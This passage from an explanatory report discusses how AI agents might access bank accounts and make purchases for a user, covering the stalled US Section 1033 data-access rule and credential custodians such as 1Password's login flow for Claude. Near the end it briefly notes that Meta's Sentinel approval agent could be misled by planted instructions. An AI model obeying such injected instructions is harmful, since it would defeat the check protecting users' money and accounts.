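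The United States nearly imposed a narrower obligation. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law. It required banks to give customers and their authorised third parties free access to account data through a dedicated interface. One aim was to stop third parties from logging in with customers' passwords to copy data.

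According to The National Law Review, bank trade groups sued on the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky later blocked enforcement. The 1 April 2026 compliance deadline for the largest banks did not take effect. The bureau began reconsidering the rule in August 2025, and in August 2026 it sent a proposed revision to the White House office that reviews regulations. It had not published a final version by the time of the October bank announcements.

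The unsettled questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative, and both matter for agents. If the final rule counts agents as representatives, Ana's bank might have to let her assistant get her data through the interface without her password. The National Law Review expects that a rule with a secure interface and reasonable fees would give banks a legal basis and a financial incentive to treat agents as authorised third parties.

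The 2024 rule was about access to data, so even a revived version wouldn't necessarily require a bank to carry out a payment that Ana's assistant requests. The current split between reading account data and making payments could therefore continue.

### Could a custodian act in Ana's place?

A custodian like the one in section 6, holding Ana's password for seller C, might make seller C's consent unnecessary. The assistant would propose an order, and the custodian would check it against her signed grant, then log in as Ana and buy the ticket. Seller C wouldn't have to support any grant format, and the language model would never see the password.

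Parts of this already exist. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes how the password manager 1Password works with Anthropic's assistant, Claude:

1. When Claude reaches a login page, 1Password shows the user which login it needs and why.
2. The user approves with a fingerprint or another biometric check.
3. 1Password fills in the login on the page, and Claude never sees the password or any one-time code.
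4. 1Password checks that the page hasn't exposed the secrets. Access ends when the task is complete.

This protects the password, but the user approves a login and not a purchase. Once Claude is inside the account, something else has to enforce a $150 limit. According to Meta, Muse also keeps credentials in secure storage, but a separate agent called Sentinel has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks the user for permission when needed. Meta doesn't mention signed grants, and because Sentinel is itself an agent, planted instructions might mislead it.

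The services' main objections apply even to a careful custodian. JPMorgan Chase doesn't permit any third party to obtain a customer's login and use it for her, however good its security. Amazon objects to Muse's apparent storage of credentials even though Meta says that Muse can't see them. Services also see a company that holds thousands of customers' passwords as an attractive target for thieves. If the custodian makes a mistake and the bank's terms treat the custodian's actions as Ana's, she bears the loss unless the custodian compensates her or the law protects her.

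A custodian also has to decide whether to identify itself. If it simply logs in as Ana, seller C gets no evidence of her permission and may block the session if it detects automation. If it presents her grant, seller C has that evidence but also knows it is dealing with software, and can refuse the order for that reason.
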